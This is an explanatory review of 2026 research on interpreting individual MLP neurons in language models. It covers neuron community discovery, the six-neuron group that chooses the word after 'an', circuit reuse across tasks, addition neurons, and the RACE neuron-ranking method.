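In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata made the much broader claim that researchers can now understand most neurons in modern language models. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and earlier started OpenAI's project to explain neurons with GPT-4. That project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

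The new estimate comes from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B and counts "poles", the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, and another 7% had two related ones. Counting poles makes neurons look simpler. For example, the Llama neuron that responds to "it" on one side and to Russian words on the other could count as two poles with one job each, instead of as one polysemantic neuron.

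Cammarata argues that many seemingly unrelated responses develop gradually, each extending an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as a single job.

The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) describes some sharp criticism of the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

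A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' active neurons to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Different neurons are weak on different tokens, so this doesn't mean the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons.

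Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents describe each neuron. Using only the description, another model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy. The description "animals" would often pass for a neuron that responds only to cats, because most random passages don't mention animals. In a harder test, the team used the descriptions to predict strong activations token by token. Substituting these predictions for an ablated neuron's real values repaired 73% of the maximum damage the method could have repaired.

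The result for weak activations comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested needed 12% of its active neurons when the count included an expert that processes every token, compared with the 7.8% that they reported.

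These numbers are far larger than 200, but they don't contradict the grammar result. Predicting ordinary text can involve vocabulary, facts, style and much else, whereas the circuit in Llama only had to supply the difference between a singular and a plural verb.

The choice of text may also affect how interpretable neurons seem, as it did in BERT. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing Goodfire's methods on nonsense text, prompts designed to bypass safety training, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.

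Researchers can also interpret a neuron by what it adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the name "John" in unrelated questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Some of the consistency in a neuron's effect comes from the architecture, because a neuron always adds a multiple of the same column of weights. Researchers also can't predict when a neuron will activate just from knowing what it adds.

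In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons chosen by their apparent meaning are useful in practice. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as trained methods.

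## Six neurons that choose the word after "an"

Researchers found the agreement circuit in Llama by investigating a question they had chosen in advance. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues at Goodfire instead started by looking for groups of MLP neurons that matter together on many different prompts, and only then asked what each group does. One of these groups has six neurons that make the model follow "an" with a word such as "essential" instead of "crucial".

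### Finding groups without choosing a task

The team ran ten million prompts through Llama 3.1 8B. Half came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical texts. The search had five steps:

1. For each prompt, score every neuron at the last token by its activation times the gradient of the log probability of the model's most likely next token. Ignore the sign, and keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers.
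2. Count how often each pair of neurons makes these lists on the same prompt, and link pairs that do so much more often than chance predicts.
3. Divide the resulting network into groups of strongly linked neurons, called communities.
4. Take out the "always on" neurons, and keep groups with at most 128 members.
5. Test each group by ablation on another ten million prompts.

Step two has to correct for how often each neuron makes the lists. If one neuron makes them on a tenth of all prompts and another on a hundredth, they will appear together on about 10,000 prompts by chance. Two neurons that each appear on only 1,000 prompts would appear together 0.1 times on average, so 50 joint appearances would be far more than expected. The team weighted each link by a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the expected one. A simple calculation gives the first pair a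 z-score of 0 and the second about 158. The team required a z-score of at least 8 and at least five joint appearances for a link. The five-appearance minimum matters for rare neurons, since just three joint appearances would give the second pair a z-score of about 9.

For step three, the team used the Leiden algorithm, which has a resolution setting. *From Louvain to Leiden* (2018), which introduced the algorithm, describes this setting as a threshold that the density of links should reach within groups but not between them. A higher setting gives more, smaller groups. Shilov and colleagues found that no single value suited every behaviour, so they used six values from 32 to 1,024 and pooled the resulting groups.

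The 17 "always on" neurons were those that appeared in the lists for more than 20% of prompts. They resemble the 12 neurons that Arora and colleagues removed by hand because they appeared in every circuit. Shilov and colleagues excluded the 17 neurons from the groups but left them working when testing whether a group was sufficient, so no group was shown to be sufficient without them.

### Three tests for a group

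The tests compare the model's next-token probabilities before an ablation, $p$, with those after it, $q$. KL divergence measures the difference by averaging the fall in each token's log probability, weighted by how likely the token was originally:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The divergence is 0 if nothing has changed. If the model was certain of a token, a fall in that token's probability to 82% gives a divergence of 0.2, a fall to 50% gives 0.69, and a fall to 0.7% gives about 5.

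For a given prompt, the team picked some of the layers that a group spans and ran three tests there, setting neurons to zero at the last token only:

- Necessity: removing the group must give a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Sufficiency: removing all the other MLP neurons in those layers, apart from the always-on ones, must give at most 0.2.
- Layer necessity: removing the group as well, so that only the always-on neurons are left, must give at least 0.7.

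The third test guards against trivial success. If a prompt hardly depends on the MLPs in those layers, any group of neurons would seem sufficient, because removing the rest would do no harm.

### What the six neurons do

The group for "an" passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended with the article "an". To find out how often the group matters after "an", Shilov and colleagues took 8,000 random prompts ending with the word, whether or not the group had passed the tests on them. They focused on six of its neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14. The model's original first choice had an average probability of 0.57. The table shows the average change in that probability and the median KL divergence.

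| Intervention in the six layers | Median divergence | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove everything except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Remove everything except the six and the four | 0.053 | 0.08 |

These layers have 86,016 MLP neurons, but on most of the prompts the model needed only ten of them to make nearly the same prediction. The six neurons hardly affected the prediction on a few prompts, such as those where "example" completes the stock phrase "to give you an".

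Removing the six neurons had a larger median effect than removing them together with nearly everything else in their layers. Some of the remaining neurons may make words that begin with a consonant more likely, and these would do more harm once the six are gone. Mueller and colleagues suggested a similar explanation after finding that changing all of M-BERT's neurons had less effect on verb agreement than changing a few hundred.

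Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged, but a selected group can have a larger effect than random neurons without carrying any relevant information. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found such a group in Qwen3-0.6B. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead on questions about capital cities by 27%, while removing 12 random neurons had no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from a question about a different capital hardly changed the lead. Their activations were almost the same on every question, so setting them to zero had removed a near-constant signal that the model relied on, rather than information about a particular capital.

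Shilov and colleagues also used zero ablation, but this objection applies less to the "an" group. A constant signal would probably matter after many different words, whereas this group passed almost exclusively after "an". The team tested a group only on prompts where at least one of its members had appeared on the lists, so the 99.7% doesn't cover all ten million prompts. It is still much stronger evidence of a specific function than the random control.

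The group is sufficient only within its six layers. The MLPs in the other 26 layers and all the attention blocks worked normally, and they are presumably the main reason "essential" is a better choice than "orange".

### Sixty-four combinations

The group's success doesn't show what each of the six neurons contributes, so the team tested all 64 subsets of them. For each one, they removed all the other MLP neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones, and measured the average divergence on 100 prompts that the full group had passed. The table gives some of the results and names each neuron by its layer, so L14 is neuron 11888 in layer 14.

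| Neurons kept | Neurons removed | Mean divergence |
|---|---|---|
| All six | None | 0.06 |
| All except L14 | L14 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| L5, L14 | L2, L8, L12, L13 | 0.07 |
| L5, L12 | L2, L8, L13, L14 | about 0.2 |
| L2, L8, L12, L13 | L5, L14 | 0.65 |
| L14 | The other five | 0.68 |
| L2, L8, L13 | L5, L12, L14 | 2.20 |
| None | All six | 4.56 |

L14 has the largest effect of the six neurons when tested alone. It reduces the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, which is 86% of the reduction that the whole group achieves. But removing it from the full group barely changes the divergence. How important L14 appears therefore depends on whether a researcher adds neurons one at a time or removes them one at a time.

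Removing any one of the six neurons leaves the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, so ordinary ablation would suggest that none of them matters. The two identical neurons in the earlier example also masked each other's importance, but these six are unequal, and each has more than one partner that can be removed. Removing L14 and L5 together raises the divergence to 0.65, and removing L12 as well raises it to 2.20.

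Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", in which neurons contribute unequally to the same result and can partly replace one another. Simple addition can produce this pattern. Suppose that, without the six neurons, words starting with a vowel have log-odds of −4.5, or a probability of about 1%. L14 adds 4.5 and the other five neurons together add 8.4. L14 alone then brings the probability to 50%, for a divergence of 0.69. The other five alone bring it to 98%, for a divergence of 0.02, and adding L14 to them can gain at most another two points. In this invented example, no neuron has to become more active when L14 is gone, because the other five already contribute more than enough.

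The size of a subset is also a poor guide to its effect. L5 and L12 preserve the prediction better than the four neurons L2, L8, L12 and L13. L5 and L14 do almost as well as all six neurons, so one method could list those two and another could list all six. Both lists would preserve the prediction, but their Jaccard overlap would be only 0.33.

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes and each would be enough by itself. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that this is rare in everyday life but very common in neural networks, so single ablations probably miss many causes.

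Testing a group of neurons by keeping it and removing the rest has a different weakness. If two parts of the network do the same thing, either can pass the test without the other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve this. In its small example network, units A and B both copy the input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B are equally small, and both reproduce the output perfectly.

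Interventions on single components can show whether each one belongs in the full explanation if they switch components on as well as off. When the input is 0, setting B to 1 changes the network's output from 0 to 1. The circuit that contains only A can't reproduce this, so B must be part of the full explanation. The equivalent test for Llama would be to activate one of the six neurons after a word other than "an" and see whether words that start with a vowel become more likely.

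### When one member is critical

Some groups have much less redundancy. Another group in Llama, made up of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27, copies names from earlier in the text. In one prompt, about malware disguised as a file called Delta.exe, the model gave "Delta" a probability of almost 100% as the next word. Without the group, it predicted "location". Removing just one of the seven, neuron 6134 in layer 23, raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. For a word that started with a probability of 100%, a divergence of 7.37 would mean a fall to 0.06%.

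Both groups passed the same tests as wholes, but the model can do without any single neuron in the first group, whereas it needs one particular neuron in the second. The tests are good evidence that the model relies on each group, but they don't show that every neuron in a group is necessary or that the neurons have different functions. In the "an" group, several neurons seem to have much the same function, with different strengths.

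Yavuz examined larger groups of neurons in three small models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, starting from an example in Cammarata's essay. Qwen3-32B correctly answered "Scar" to a two-step riddle about *The Lion King*, but it answered "Simba" after 18 neurons were removed. Simba is the answer to the first step, so the model seemed to stop halfway. The example doesn't show how many of the 18 were necessary.

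Yavuz wrote 20 similar questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?", and kept the 10 or 11 that each model could answer reliably. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the values they had when the model was asked only the first step, such as "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?" This made the model prefer the answer to the first step in 28 of 32 cases, whereas changing 12 random neurons never did.

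Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In half of the 28 cases, one or two neurons were enough to change the model's preferred answer, and no case needed more than eight. In 17 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change it. This was more common when the preferred answer's original lead was small (13 of 15 cases) than when it was large (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large after seeing some of the data. A small lead is easier to overturn, so whether a neuron seems indispensable depends partly on the size of that lead.

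Yavuz's selection favoured neurons with strong individual effects, which makes small sufficient subsets easier to find. The result might differ for groups of neurons that work only in combination.

### How much the groups explain

Shilov and colleagues count a prompt as explained if some group passes all three tests in at least one layer. By this standard, their groups explained 10.3% of the new prompts. The share fell to 8.7% when a group had to pass in at least four layers at once, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. "Explained" overstates the result, because the rest of the model still works normally.

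The search also had many chances to succeed by luck, since it tried thousands of groups and many combinations of layers. To estimate the effect of luck, the team shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, keeping the size of every group and the number of groups each neuron belonged to. In a smaller run based on a million prompts, the shuffled groups explained 2.9% of prompts and the real ones 9.9%. So about 3 of the 10 percentage points may have little to do with which neurons belong together. A shuffled group still consists of influential neurons, and in a single layer one of them may be enough to explain a prompt.

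The same run compared ways of scoring neurons in step one. Groups based on the gradient alone explained 6.3% of prompts, and groups based on activation size alone explained 2.7%, slightly less than the shuffled groups. Highly active neurons are therefore a poor starting point for finding groups that work together.

To see what the groups do, the team had GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, sort 5,281 of them into classes. The team gave it examples of each group's prompts, along with the studied model's predictions before and after the group was removed.

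| Behaviour | Share of groups | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing particular words | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completing parts of words | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Groups typically have a narrow effect. One promotes "each" only in the phrase "each other", and a pair of neurons in layer 29 suppresses "fraction". The few grammar groups apply widely. In one, nine neurons determine whether "is" or "are" follows "there". The team warns that some labels may be wrong or too broad.

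Retrieval, which includes recalling facts, accounts for little of the total. This fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. But the search is also more likely to find frequent behaviours. The neurons for a phrase that occurs thousands of times have many chances to appear together, whereas a fact about one person may come up only once or twice.

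Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that the groups they find are sensitive to both the data and the resolution setting. They added about 500,000 prompts, including code, quiz questions and texts in other languages, to cover behaviours already known to depend on few neurons. The best single resolution setting explained 5.7% of prompts, and using it alone would have missed over 40% of the prompts explained by at least one of the six settings.

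At any one setting, the algorithm also puts each neuron in exactly one group. If a neuron helps with both "an" and plural nouns, the group without it may fail the tests. The search covers only the last token. When a model completes "2+5=", some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 at those tokens, and the method can't link them to the neurons that produce the answer. A behaviour may therefore depend on a small number of neurons even if the method finds no group for it.

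## Neuron circuits compared across inputs and six tasks

The six neurons after "an" do much the same thing on thousands of prompts, but the search that found them favoured neurons that recur. Researchers who start from a task usually average each neuron's score over many examples. An average can't show whether the model relies on the same neurons for each example, or whether an unrelated task would produce the same list. Li and Subramani (2026) tested both in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were similar across examples of a task, but also across different tasks. Circuits of MLP neurons differed both between tasks and between examples of the same task.

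### How the comparison worked

Li and Subramani used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. They gave each model six tasks:

- Addition uses two-digit numbers, as in "47 + 63 =".
- Boolean Logic asks for the value of expressions such as "true and (false or true)".
- IOI (indirect object identification) is the name-choosing task in which "Mary" completes a sentence about John giving someone a drink.
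- CopyColors asks multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a short passage.
- ARC Easy and ARC Challenge are two sets of multiple-choice science questions.

For each task they took 1,000 examples and paired each one with an altered prompt that has a different answer. They then built circuits in three steps:

1. Score every unit of the model on each example.
2. Keep the 10% of units with the highest scores. This is the example's circuit, $C_i$.
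3. Collect the units that appear in at least half of the 1,000 example circuits. This is the task's circuit, $S$.

In one version, the units were components, meaning attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components and Qwen3 4B has 1,188. In the other version, the units were MLP neurons, and each model has between 229,376 and 350,208 of them.

They ran everything with two scoring methods. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over five points on a path between the two prompts' word vectors. RelP, the method used to find the agreement circuit in Llama, needs only one gradient but holds parts of the model constant.

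### Consistency and specificity

Reuse measures consistency. It is the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over all $n$ examples:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If an example's circuit has 100 neurons and 30 of them are in the task's circuit, reuse for that example is 30%.

To measure specificity, Li and Subramani ablated each task's circuit and tested the model on all six tasks, using 200 new examples of each. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the fall in accuracy on task A after removing the circuit for task B. The specificity gap for task A is

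$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 90 points, and removing each of the other five circuits lowers it by 30 points on average, the gap is 60 points. A gap near zero means that removing a task's own circuit lowers accuracy on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit does on average.

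The table gives median reuse over all models and tasks, and the average specificity gap in percentage points.

| Units and method | Reuse | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The contrast holds for both scoring methods and both kinds of ablation, so it doesn't depend on the unnatural inputs that zero ablation can cause.

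In a model with 239,616 MLP neurons, such as Gemma 2 2B, an example's circuit has about 23,960 neurons. If reuse were 3.9%, about 935 of these would belong to the task's circuit, and each of the other 23,000 or so would appear in the circuits of fewer than half of the examples.

This is still far more than chance would produce. If each example's circuit were a random 10% of the neurons, a given neuron would appear in about 100 of the 1,000 circuits, with a standard deviation of 9.5. To join the task's circuit, it would have to appear in 500, which is 42 standard deviations above the average. The task's circuit would almost certainly be empty, so reuse would be zero.

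The true reuse figure for neurons is probably a little below 3.9%. In Li and Subramani's list of task circuit sizes, the median ratio of task circuit size to example circuit size is also 3.9%. By the formula, reuse could equal that ratio only if every neuron in the task's circuit appeared in every example's circuit. Hardly any neurons appeared in as many as 85% of the examples, so reuse should be between 2% and 3.4%. The component figures may be too high for the same reason, but this would explain very little of the difference between components and neurons.

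### Why component circuits look alike

Some of the consistency of component circuits follows from their size. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and nearly all of the roughly 24 components in its top 10% are MLP blocks. If we picked 24 of the 26 blocks at random for each example, each block would appear in about 92% of the circuits. All 26 would be in the task's circuit, reuse would be 100%, and every task would have the same circuit. High reuse and low specificity in this model are therefore weak evidence about how it performs any of the tasks.

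The Llama and Qwen models have many more attention heads, so the 10% limit leaves room for more variety. Even so, all six task circuits in Llama 3.2 3B shared 17 components. These were three attention heads and 14 MLP blocks, half of the model's MLP blocks. Removing 14 complete MLP blocks would presumably harm almost anything a model does. One of the three shared heads attended mostly to the start-of-text marker in every task.

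Some components seem specific to addition. Li and Subramani compared pairs of tasks and removed only the components that appeared in every example of one task but were missing from the other task's circuit. Removing addition's exclusive components eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing its exclusive components hurt accuracy on the other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

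### How specific the neuron circuits are

Neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlapped, except those for ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, which had a Jaccard overlap of 0.35 to 0.56. This is expected because both sets of questions come from the same source.

This result looks very different from that of the legal reasoning study, in which removing the top 0.5% of neurons for one task often broke all seven tasks. A likely reason is that the studies used different baselines. Onami and colleagues scored neurons by comparing each activation with zero, which favours neurons with large constant values, whereas Li and Subramani compared each prompt with an altered version of it.

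The circuits were only partly specific to their tasks, though. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the addition neurons eliminated all of the model's accuracy on addition, and removing the neurons for CopyColors or either ARC task eliminated 55% to 72% of its accuracy on that task. But removing another task's neurons also eliminated 26% to 31% of its accuracy on these four tasks. The gap also shrank with larger circuits, to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and 14.8 with RelP when the example circuits held the top 30% of neurons.

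IOI was an exception, because removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Attention heads may perform most of the computation for this task, as they do in GPT-2 small, and removing MLP neurons leaves all the heads intact. Another explanation comes from Li and Subramani's experiment with SAE features as the units. Removing the 256 features that at least half of the IOI examples shared left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top 10% of features instead lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which divides the probability by more than 160,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. A unit can therefore be highly consistent because the prompts share their wording, even if it has little to do with the answer.

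Overall, SAE features behaved much like neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, the only model tested this way, the average specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Using SAEs with four times as many features did not raise reuse on the three tasks tested.

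The feature circuits were also about ten times smaller, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. Much of this difference comes from the set-up, which selected the top 10% of the roughly 1,100 to 3,100 features with a nonzero score in each example, but the top 10% of all neurons in the model. The experiment also left the SAEs' errors in place. These accounted for up to 53% of the variation in a layer, so the feature circuits benefited from information not assigned to any feature.

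### Two methods, two circuits

The two scoring methods often selected different neurons for the same task. Their neuron circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.16, which for two sets of equal size means that they share about 28% of their neurons. The overlap exceeded 0.3 only for addition. The average is still far above chance, since two random sets of 2,000 neurons from Gemma 2 2B would have an overlap of about 0.004.

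Component circuits agreed only slightly better, with an overlap of 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method affected the component circuits more than the choice of task did. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG selected almost only MLP blocks, while about half of the components in a typical RelP circuit were attention heads.

Some of this disagreement may come from where each method measures the gradient. EAP-IG averages it along the path between the two prompts, while RelP, as Li and Subramani used it, measures it at the altered prompt. The two methods could therefore give a neuron different scores even without RelP's special rules.

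Despite this, both methods led to the same conclusions about consistency and specificity, and removing either method's neuron circuits did much more harm than removing random neurons. Redundancy could explain why both sets of neurons matter.

### Low reuse and small working circuits

The low reuse of neurons is compatible with the results for the agreement circuit in Llama 3.1 8B because the two studies differ in several ways. In that circuit, about 200 neurons were enough to determine whether the verb was singular or plural.

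One difference is whether neurons are selected before or after the examples are combined. Arora and colleagues averaged each neuron's score over 300 pairs of sentences and then selected the highest-scoring neurons. Li and Subramani selected neurons for each example and then counted how often each one appeared. Suppose neuron A scores 10 on 40% of examples and 0 on the rest, while neuron B scores 3 on every example, which is always enough to be selected. Their averages are 4 and 3, so the first method ranks A above B. The second method keeps B but drops A because A appears in fewer than half of the circuits.

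Circuit size also affects how consistent circuits appear across examples. Even if the 200 most important neurons were the same for every example, they would make up only 0.8% of a circuit with 23,960 neurons. Most of the other neurons probably have small scores, and slight changes can push them above or below the cut-off. In support of this explanation, the median ratio of a task circuit's size to an example circuit's size rose from 3.9% to 9.4% when the example circuits held the top 1% of neurons instead of the top 10%. The neurons with the highest scores were therefore more consistent than the rest, although most of them still varied.

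The examples also varied more in some tasks than in others. ARC questions cover many scientific topics, and the ARC Challenge circuits were less than 1% as large as an example's circuit. CopyColors prompts are much more uniform, and the circuits for that task were 13% to 30% as large as an example's circuit. The sentences in the agreement study were even more uniform because they came from only four templates.

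A small circuit can therefore work well on average for a narrow set of prompts, even if the model relies on somewhat different neurons for each prompt. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this has not been tested directly. A direct test would measure reuse in circuits of about 200 neurons on the agreement sentences.

### Addition neurons shared by four tasks

Some neurons do recur across tasks that share a computation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February in later layers. It uses the same small group of MLP neurons for this as for ordinary addition and for questions about hours and weekdays.

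They located the neurons in three steps:

1. For each task, find a few directions in the residual stream after layer 18 that carry the answer. Copying the values along these directions from one prompt into another should make the model give the first prompt's answer.
2. For each of the layer's 14,336 MLP neurons, measure how much of its column of output weights, $d$, lies along these directions. If the columns of $R$ are the directions, the score is $\omega = \lVert R^{\top} d\rVert / \lVert d\rVert$.
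3. Keep the neurons with a score above 0.4.

For addition, they used 16 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, so a random column would score only about 0.06. They picked the threshold of 0.4 by eye.

This gave 28 neurons for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All the neurons for the other three tasks, except one for hours, were among the 28 for addition. Two unrelated lists of 28 and 15 neurons from this layer would almost certainly have none in common. Feucht and colleagues searched for the directions separately for each task, so the procedure did not force the lists to match.

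They then set neurons in layer 18 to zero. The table gives the accuracy for sums of numbers up to 100, and for questions that go forward by at most one week, year or day.

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed | Signs of the 28 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% |
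| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% |

Reversing the neurons' signs did more harm than removing them, so the sign seems to carry information that the model uses. For the critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found in a larger Llama model, removal did more harm than reversal, which suggested that only their large size mattered.

The neurons respond to sums in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For example, one of the two neurons with a cycle of 2 responds when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and the other responds when two even numbers give an even sum. The neurons that matter for addition but not for months or weekdays have longer cycles, which are of little use for small sums.

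These cycles could also make a real mechanism look inconsistent. A neuron that is active for some sums and silent for others may rank among the top neurons for fewer than half of the addition problems, even if the model uses the same group of neurons for all of them. Low reuse of single neurons therefore doesn't rule out a mechanism that all the examples share.

Feucht and colleagues also tried two rewordings of each type of question. Removing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy every time, for instance from 95% to 50% on a new weekday question. Keeping only the 28 preserved most of the accuracy on five of the six rewordings. On the sixth, a question about the time of a flight, accuracy fell from 39% to 20%, slightly lower than when they removed the 28. So the evidence that these neurons are necessary is more consistent across wordings than the evidence that they are sufficient. Both tests left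 every other layer intact, all four tasks involve adding, and the experiments covered only one model.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* partly recovered these neurons with a much simpler gradient score. Shilov and colleagues averaged the score over 256 prompts per task and took the top 40 neurons in layer 18. These included 17 of the 28 neurons for addition, 20 of the 26 for hours, 13 of the 16 for months and 14 of the 15 for weekdays. A selection of 40 can more easily include nearly all of a short list than of a long one, so the method may not be better for weekdays than for addition.

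For addition, the list also contained 23 neurons outside the 28, so the Jaccard overlap was 0.33. These 23 are not necessarily mistakes. When Feucht and colleagues kept only their 28 neurons, most of the new errors involved large numbers, which suggests their threshold had excluded some neurons with long cycles.

### Ranking neurons by a lower bound

In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to build consistency into the ranking. Their method gives a neuron a high score if its average contribution is large and unlikely to be due to chance.

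For an MLP neuron, it first measures how much the neuron contributes to the output of its own MLP block at each token. If $a_j$ is the neuron's activation, $w_j$ its column of output weights and $\hat d$ a vector of length 1 in the direction of the block's output, the neuron's contribution is

$$e_j = a_j\,(w_j \cdot \hat d)$$

A neuron's contribution is positive if it pushes in the same direction as the block, and negative if it pushes against it. The contributions of all the neurons add up to the length of the block's output. Calculating them requires no gradients, and in the team's measurements it added 63% to the computation needed to run the model. Two gradient methods added more than 140 times that computation.

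The method then calculates a lower bound on each neuron's mean contribution. For a large number of tokens $n$, the score is approximately

$$\text{score}_j \approx \bar e_j - 1.65\,\frac{s_j}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar e_j$ is the mean and $s_j$ the standard deviation. Neurons whose bound is below zero score zero.

Suppose neuron A has a mean contribution of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 3, while B has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 tokens, A scores about 0.01 and B scores 0.22, so B ranks higher. With 98,560 tokens, the number the team used for coding problems in Qwen3 4B, A scores 0.48 and B scores 0.30. A's contribution still varies as much as before, but the larger sample gives a precise estimate of its mean. With this much data, RACE therefore ranks neurons almost entirely by their mean contribution, and consistency has little effect.

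The formula also treats the tokens as independent, although all 98,560 came from answers to only 378 problems. Tokens from the same answer tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

### Testing the neurons on a second dataset

Wang and colleagues ranked neurons on one dataset, then removed the top-ranked ones and measured the effect on another dataset from the same domain. For code, they ranked neurons on MBPP+ and tested on HumanEval+, both sets of Python problems. For mathematics, they ranked neurons on MATH-500 and tested on problems from the AMC, an American school competition. They skipped neurons that also ranked highly on Wikipedia articles, to avoid removing ones that are important for all text. They set 1% of the MLP neurons in each layer to zero, about 3,500 in all. The table shows the results for Qwen3 4B.

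| Test | Unchanged | Code neurons removed | Mathematics neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (code) | 82.3% | 3.2% | 70.2% |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 83.5% | 1.2% | 67.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.4% | 85.4% | 29.0% |
| AMC (mathematics) | 87.3% | 75.1% | 11.9% |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 81.4% | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.5% | 52.5% | 40.4% |

Removing either set of neurons greatly lowered accuracy on the second dataset in the same domain and had much less effect on the other tests. This is good evidence that the choice of neurons doesn't depend only on peculiarities of the first dataset. In OLMo 3.1 32B, a larger model, removing the mathematics neurons likewise lowered accuracy on AMC from 79.9% to 14.2%, but accuracy on general knowledge only from 84.7% to 82.7%.

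The lower bound explains only part of RACE's results. Ranking neurons by their plain mean contribution gave similar scores in Qwen3 4B, with 2.4% on HumanEval+ after removing the code neurons and 12.7% on AMC after removing the mathematics neurons. RACE was somewhat more specific for mathematics, since removing the mathematics neurons it chose left HumanEval+ at 67.5%, compared with 55.5% for those chosen by the plain mean.

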